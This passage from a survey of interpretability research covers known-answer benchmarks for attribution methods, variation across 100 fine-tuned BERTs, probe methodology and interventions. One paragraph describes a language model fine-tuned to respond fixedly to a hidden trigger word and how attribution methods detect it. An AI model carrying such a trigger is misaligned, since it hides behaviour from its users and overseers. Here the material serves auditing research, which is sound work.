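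It is also unclear whether each string has one correct heatmap. In "aacb" either "a" is enough for a yes, so occlusion gives both of them zero on the seven-counter network. Those scores are wrong if a heatmap should show which letters formed a listed pair, as Hao framed it, but right if it should show whether the answer depended on each letter alone. The expected heatmaps are also based on the task rather than the network. If an explanation should be faithful to what a network computed, two networks that work differently might need different heatmaps. This objection applies less to the removal test, which only checks whether the answer depended on the high-scoring letters, and four of the five methods still failed that test on the finite-state network.

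The closest later study, *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence on how realistic hand-built networks are. It paired small hand-built networks with trained ones, and each pair tested a single kind of behavior. In a test where some inputs cancel the effect of others, the hand-built network made integrated gradients look less accurate than it was on the trained networks, with an average squared error of 0.175 compared with 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. In most of the other tests, the methods did worse on the trained networks, partly because those networks had not learned their tasks perfectly.

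The same study included a language model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. On the version that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time assigned all of the attribution to the trigger. Integrated gradients assigned it 4% and ranked last. The method probably did poorly for the same reason as on "accb", which is that the path from the baseline to the real input runs through vectors that don't correspond to any word.

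### From known words to known circuits

Most later work with known answers examines which components of a network produce its output, rather than which input words matter. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated what Hao had done by hand, with a compiler that turns a short readable program into the weights of a Transformer. In one example, the Transformer computes the share of letters so far that are x's. An early layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

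Compiled networks resemble trained ones even less than Hao's do, since most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by using training to compress them. A compressed sorting network kept nearly perfect accuracy but encoded each item's target position differently from the original program, so the program was no longer a correct account of how the network worked. They recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

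In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small Transformers with realistic weights and known circuits. During training, they repeatedly swapped one component's activations for those it would have on another input. Training rewarded the network if its output then changed as the program predicted, and penalized it if components with no assigned role affected the output at all. The papers they cite for the swapping technique include one by Geiger, Richardson and Potts from BlackboxNLP 2020.

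These networks had very small gradients, and Hao's finding about saturation recurred. A method that estimates each connection's importance from plain gradients did poorly, while a version with integrated gradients did about as well as testing the connections by direct intervention. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a similar contrast in language models. On addition, the components chosen by integrated gradients scored 1.20 on a measure of how much of the model's performance they preserve, compared with 0.14 for those chosen by gradient×input. On one subject-verb agreement task, the scores were nearly equal, at 1.25 and 1.21.

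Few circuits are known so far, so benchmarks mostly use indirect measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) included one model trained to contain a known circuit and scored methods on it by how often they ranked a true connection above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81, while direct intervention on each connection scored only 0.28. Yet on GPT-2, whose true circuit is not known for certain, direct intervention did best on a measure of how closely the chosen circuit reproduces the model's behavior. Mueller and colleagues suggest that running it on fewer examples may have contributed to the low score, but the discrepancy is still a reason not to trust the indirect measure too far. The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task used this benchmark, but Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report no scores for the newly submitted methods on the model with the known circuit.

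By 2026 researchers were using known circuits to test how well AI systems could explain neural networks. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language-model agents 84 of the InterpBench circuits and asked what each component did. The agents chose the right one of five broad roles for up to 79% of components and identified the overall task for up to 83% of circuits. Their detailed descriptions were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. Using artificial circuits also made it less likely that an agent was just remembering a published explanation, as it might with a famous natural circuit.

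Other studies build a known answer into a full language model. *Pando* (2026) fine-tunes models to follow decision rules, on the reasoning that a method that struggles in such a favorable setting is unlikely to work in a real audit. Hao's realism problem remains, though. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of such purpose-built models depends strongly on how they were trained.

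### One hundred BERTs

Even a perfect method would explain only the network it was applied to, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about BERT in general. McCoy and colleagues tested how safely researchers can generalize from one network by fine-tuning BERT 100 times on the same data. Every run used the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the random order of the training examples.

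As in SNLI, the task was to choose one of three labels: implies, contradicts or neither. The training data came from MNLI, a large collection. On ordinary MNLI test examples the 100 models were almost interchangeable, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

The models were then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This is often true in ordinary data, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with the subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

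| HANS examples where word overlap misleads | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five together | 5% | 55% | 28% |

The better models probably weren't just readier to answer no, because all 100 scored at least 93% on the matching examples where word overlap gives the right answer. Chance in the choice of test examples can't produce a range from 0% to 66% either, though it does matter for small differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller BERT 1,000 times on another task and estimated that most of the variation in its test scores came from the limited test set, not from real differences in quality.

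McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one it finds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this with a later analysis of the same 100 models. It reports that the models that handled the overlap examples relatively well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning separate regions of weights where the error that training reduces is low. The models therefore seem to have learned two kinds of solution rather than noisy versions of one.

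If two groups had each fine-tuned one BERT, one could have reported that BERT ignores who did what to whom, and the other that it has some grasp of it, and each would have been right about its own model. The ordinary test scores would not have revealed this difference. On the passives, all 100 models failed, so a single run would have given the right impression, but nobody could have known that without the other 99.

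A single model is still a good subject if it is the one people will use. Repeated training runs matter when a researcher wants to attribute a result to an architecture or a training method. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that interpretability methods should consistently identify the same mechanisms across runs. That standard is reasonable for repeated analyses of one model, but it could be a mistake to apply it across separately trained models. The BERTs that ignored word order probably work differently inside from the ones that did not, and a good method should find the difference.

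## What probes show about fine-tuned language models

Many of the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned ignored who did what to whom. Either fine-tuning had erased what BERT encoded about subjects and objects, or the models still encoded it but didn't use it. Several other workshop papers examined this kind of question, mostly with probes.

Researchers run labeled sentences through a network whose weights stay fixed, train a probe to predict the labels from the resulting representations, and test it on new sentences. If it predicts the labels well, the representations contain enough information to do so. But a strong probe trained on many examples may have learned the task itself.

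Merchant and Rahimtoroghi's part-of-speech probe reached an F1 score of 97.5 out of 100 on the trained BERT. As a baseline, they also tested a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and the probe still reached 83.9. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, and most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can score well by memorizing which vectors go with which tag.

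### Three ways to judge a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure how much a probe can memorize. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. A good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control:

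selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, an LSTM-based language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting that layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

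The weak point is the assumption that success on the control task is due to the probe alone. Representations also encode word identity, which is all the task requires. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where one probe scored as the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured effort instead. Suppose Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of 45 part-of-speech tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. With a probe that gives the right tag a probability of one half, it takes 1 bit. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

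In the simpler of their two versions, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ(block i+1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next block. The code is short if a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples.

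On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), which makes no sense if accuracy measures linguistic information. But the control labels had a longer description length, meaning they took more data to send (302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real labels). Accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs on that layer, and description length never did. Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly. On ELMo's first layer above the embeddings, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

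Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the worry altogether. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation R holds about a label T, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy, or its average error in bits. An imperfect probe can only underestimate the information, so the strongest probe available gives the best estimate. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding the information.

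To put the result in context, they subtracted the information in a reduced version of the representation, c(R), which keeps only the identity of the word:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In tests on eleven languages, BERT gave a higher estimate than the word alone for parts of speech in only five languages. For grammatical relations between words, it gave a higher estimate in all eleven, but by 12% at most.

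Pimentel and colleagues pointed out an awkward consequence of their argument. BERT computes its representations from the sentence, so it can't add information about the sentence's grammar, and it loses none if no two sentences share a representation. The same is true of a BERT with random weights, so mutual information gives no reason to prefer the trained one. Training changes how easily the information can be extracted, and they agreed that the field needed a formal definition of that. Description length is the closest of the three to such a definition, and it seems the best suited to studying what fine-tuning does.

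### Does fine-tuning erase what BERT encodes?

Merchant and Rahimtoroghi fine-tuned the smaller BERT separately on three tasks: MNLI, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which). They compared each fine-tuned model with the original, mainly using edge probes. An edge probe is a classifier with a hidden layer that receives only the vectors of the words or phrases it has to label. The table gives the original BERT's F1 score on four of the eight probing tasks and the change from that score in each other case.

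| Edge probe | Original BERT | Random BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −24.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 92.9 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Relation between two things | 79.5 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Repeating the fine-tuning moved the scores by about 0.7 points, so many of these changes are close to noise. The biggest exception is a 4.4-point gain on phrase types ("constituents") after training on parsing, a closely related task. All of the changes are small compared with the gap between a trained and a random network.

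A second test, the structural probe, looks for a linear transformation B under which the distances between word vectors match the distances between the words in the sentence's parse tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j in the tree

After fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, this probe did about as well as before, except for a small drop in the last layer. After fine-tuning on parsing, it did better from layer 5 upwards. Merchant and Rahimtoroghi also used description-length probes to check whether the information had survived but become harder to extract, and found little difference on most tasks.

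Probes detect only the properties researchers test for, so the study also measured change without labels. For 5,000 words, it computed the similarity between every pair of word vectors in the original BERT and again in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The lower layers hardly changed. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. Fine-tuning on SQuAD changed the model from about layer 8 up, and fine-tuning on parsing changed it from layer 4 or 5 up. Freezing experiments were consistent with this. On MNLI, for example, holding the lower layers fixed during fine-tuning did little harm unless the last two layers were also frozen. The changes were also smaller on Wikipedia sentences than on text like the fine-tuning data.

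Merchant and Rahimtoroghi concluded that fine-tuning is conservative and preserves linguistic features. If so, the BERT models that relied on word overlap probably had better information available but didn't use it.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, were more cautious about what any change in probe accuracy means. They trained 390 linear probes on BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa (trained for longer on more text) and ALBERT (which reuses the same weights in every layer). One probe was trained to detect whether two neighboring words in a sentence had been swapped. Its input was a single vector for the whole sentence, which they obtained either by taking the vector of the first token, a special marker that the fine-tuned classifier also reads, or by averaging the vectors of all the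 tokens.

The table shows how fine-tuning changed the accuracy of this word-order probe in layers 7 to 12, in percentage points. One fine-tuning task was to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, and the other was to judge film reviews.

| Model | Acceptability, first token | Acceptability, average | Film reviews, first token | Film reviews, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
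| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Mosbach and colleagues suggest that most of the information about word order was already present across the sentence, and that fine-tuning moved more of it into the first token. If learning to judge grammar had taught the models more about word order, the average should have improved about as much as the first column, but it improved less. In RoBERTa, the first token's attention spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers after fine-tuning. It hardly spread when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the average vector instead.

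The losses after training on film reviews are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning also made BERT and RoBERTa worse at their original training task, predicting hidden words, and more so with film reviews than with acceptability. The damage was in the last layers. This suggests the representations had changed a good deal, but Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information about word order was gone or was still there but no longer readable by a linear probe.

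In a footnote, they cite Merchant and Rahimtoroghi's claim that the gain on phrase types came from improved linguistic knowledge as an example of the reasoning they question. That claim seems fairly safe, since the structural probe also improved after fine-tuning on parsing, and training on syntax would be expected to improve knowledge of syntax, but the general warning is still right. The two papers also conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they used very different probes. Merchant and Rahimtoroghi's edge probes were nonlinear and could draw on every layer at once, so they could still find information that had disappeared from the top layer but survived lower down, whereas a linear probe on the top layer alone would register a loss.

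Neither paper controlled for the amount of fine-tuning, which Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) found strongly affects probe results in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*. They fine-tuned BERT to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. After fine-tuning on 364,000 pairs of questions, accuracy on the word-order probe in the last layer fell from 83.2% to 54.1%, barely above guessing. With 7,000 pairs, it fell by 5.7 points. The number of training steps seems to be responsible rather than the variety of examples, because the results differed by only 0.1 points when both datasets were given the same number of steps. Differences in probe results between tasks with large and small datasets may therefore reflect the length of training more than the tasks themselves.

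Later work offers some support for the view that fine-tuning is conservative. Zhou and Srikumar (2022) report in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that fine-tuning pushes examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving their original spatial arrangement.

### Does the model use what it encodes?

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens to the output. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) did this for a simple rule about negation. Flowers are plants, so "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication, so the sentence about plants implies the one about flowers.

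They built 2,678 sentence pairs of this kind, 1,202 of them with "not". A BERT fine-tuned on the standard SNLI data correctly labeled 94.4% of the pairs without negation but only 2.2% of those with it, so it evidently ignored the "not". After further training on some of the negated pairs, it scored 90.0% on negated pairs with new words, but that score doesn't show how BERT was solving the task.

Geiger and colleagues wrote down the obvious algorithm: work out which of the two swapped words is more general, store the answer in a variable, and reverse it if the sentence contains "not". They then looked for that variable in 36 of BERT's vectors, those for the two swapped words and the first token in each of 12 layers. Linear probes could read it from 34 of the 36 with high accuracy and selectivity, so they did little to show where BERT used it.

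The next step was what they called an interchange intervention. Take the pair "not holding plants" and "not holding flowers", for which the right answer is that the first implies the second. While BERT processes it, replace the vector for "flowers" at one layer with the vector for "dogs" from another pair, in which "dogs" had replaced "pugs". If that vector stores the relation between the swapped words, BERT should now proceed as if the new word were the more general one, and its answer should flip. In general, for a location L and any two examples i and j, the network matches the algorithm if

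BERT's output on i with L taken from j = the algorithm's output on i with its variable taken from j

They picked the most promising location, the second sentence's swapped word at layer 3, and ran all roughly 7 million possible swaps there. A search then found groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect, the largest with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸.

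This is evidence of use that probes alone could not have supplied, but it is quite limited. The largest group is less than 4% of the data and covers only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words. Beating chance is also weaker evidence than it appears, because similar words have similar vectors, so swapping them would tend to have related effects whatever algorithm BERT was running. Geiger and colleagues claimed only that BERT "partially embeds" the rule. They noted that other locations, or parts of a vector instead of the whole, might give a better match.

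In *Tracking the Traces of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations*, Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues (2020) examined words in pairs of sentences such as "The mafia kidnapped the millionaire" and "The millionaire was kidnapped by the mafia". A linear classifier could predict from BERT's vector for a single verb or noun whether its sentence was active or passive, usually with at least 95% accuracy. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier couldn't have succeeded by memorizing words.

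They then erased the difference with a technique called iterative nullspace projection, which other researchers had developed to remove gender bias. It trains a linear classifier, takes the direction w along which the classifier separates the two groups, and deletes that direction from every vector x:

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

The method then trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats. After two rounds, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The same happened for negation, and for the encoders of two translation models. The vectors of a word in the active and passive versions moved closer together, as they should if the word means the same in both. Deleting directions can only shrink distances, but it didn't shrink them all, since those between uses of a word within active or within passive sentences stayed about the same.

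The erasure transferred poorly to new data for BERT, but mostly transferred for the translation models. For BERT, directions learned on sentences generated from templates removed much less of the information from sentences in an existing dataset, and a new classifier could still separate active from passive fairly well. A probe that detects passive sentences from BERT's representations may therefore rely partly on quirks of its training sentences.

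Celikkanat and colleagues measured how similar words became, not whether BERT's predictions changed, so their experiment doesn't settle whether BERT uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues used the same erasure technique and measured the effect on BERT's predictions. They found that how well a probe can read a property is a poor guide to how much those predictions depend on it.

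### Causal abstraction and recent probes

In 2020 Geiger and colleagues described their intervention method as "not yet formally grounded". The next year Geiger and Potts, with Hanson Lu and Thomas Icard, gave it a formal basis in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching part always have corresponding effects. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so researchers report the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. Later versions of the method search for directions within a vector instead of swapping the whole vector.

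That search has revived the old argument about strong probes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues, including Pimentel, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching may be arbitrarily complex. They also obtained perfect scores on language models with random weights. An intervention is therefore better evidence than a probe only if the matching is kept simple, and researchers have not agreed on how simple it must be.

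Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, are still the standard remedy for ordinary probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, presents control tasks and selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random word tags much as Hewitt and Liang did.

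Other researchers adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to hidden states from the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The probes predict which states will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, all 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. Because the labels record the results of the transplants, they tie the probes to what a state does in the model as well as to what someone can read from it.
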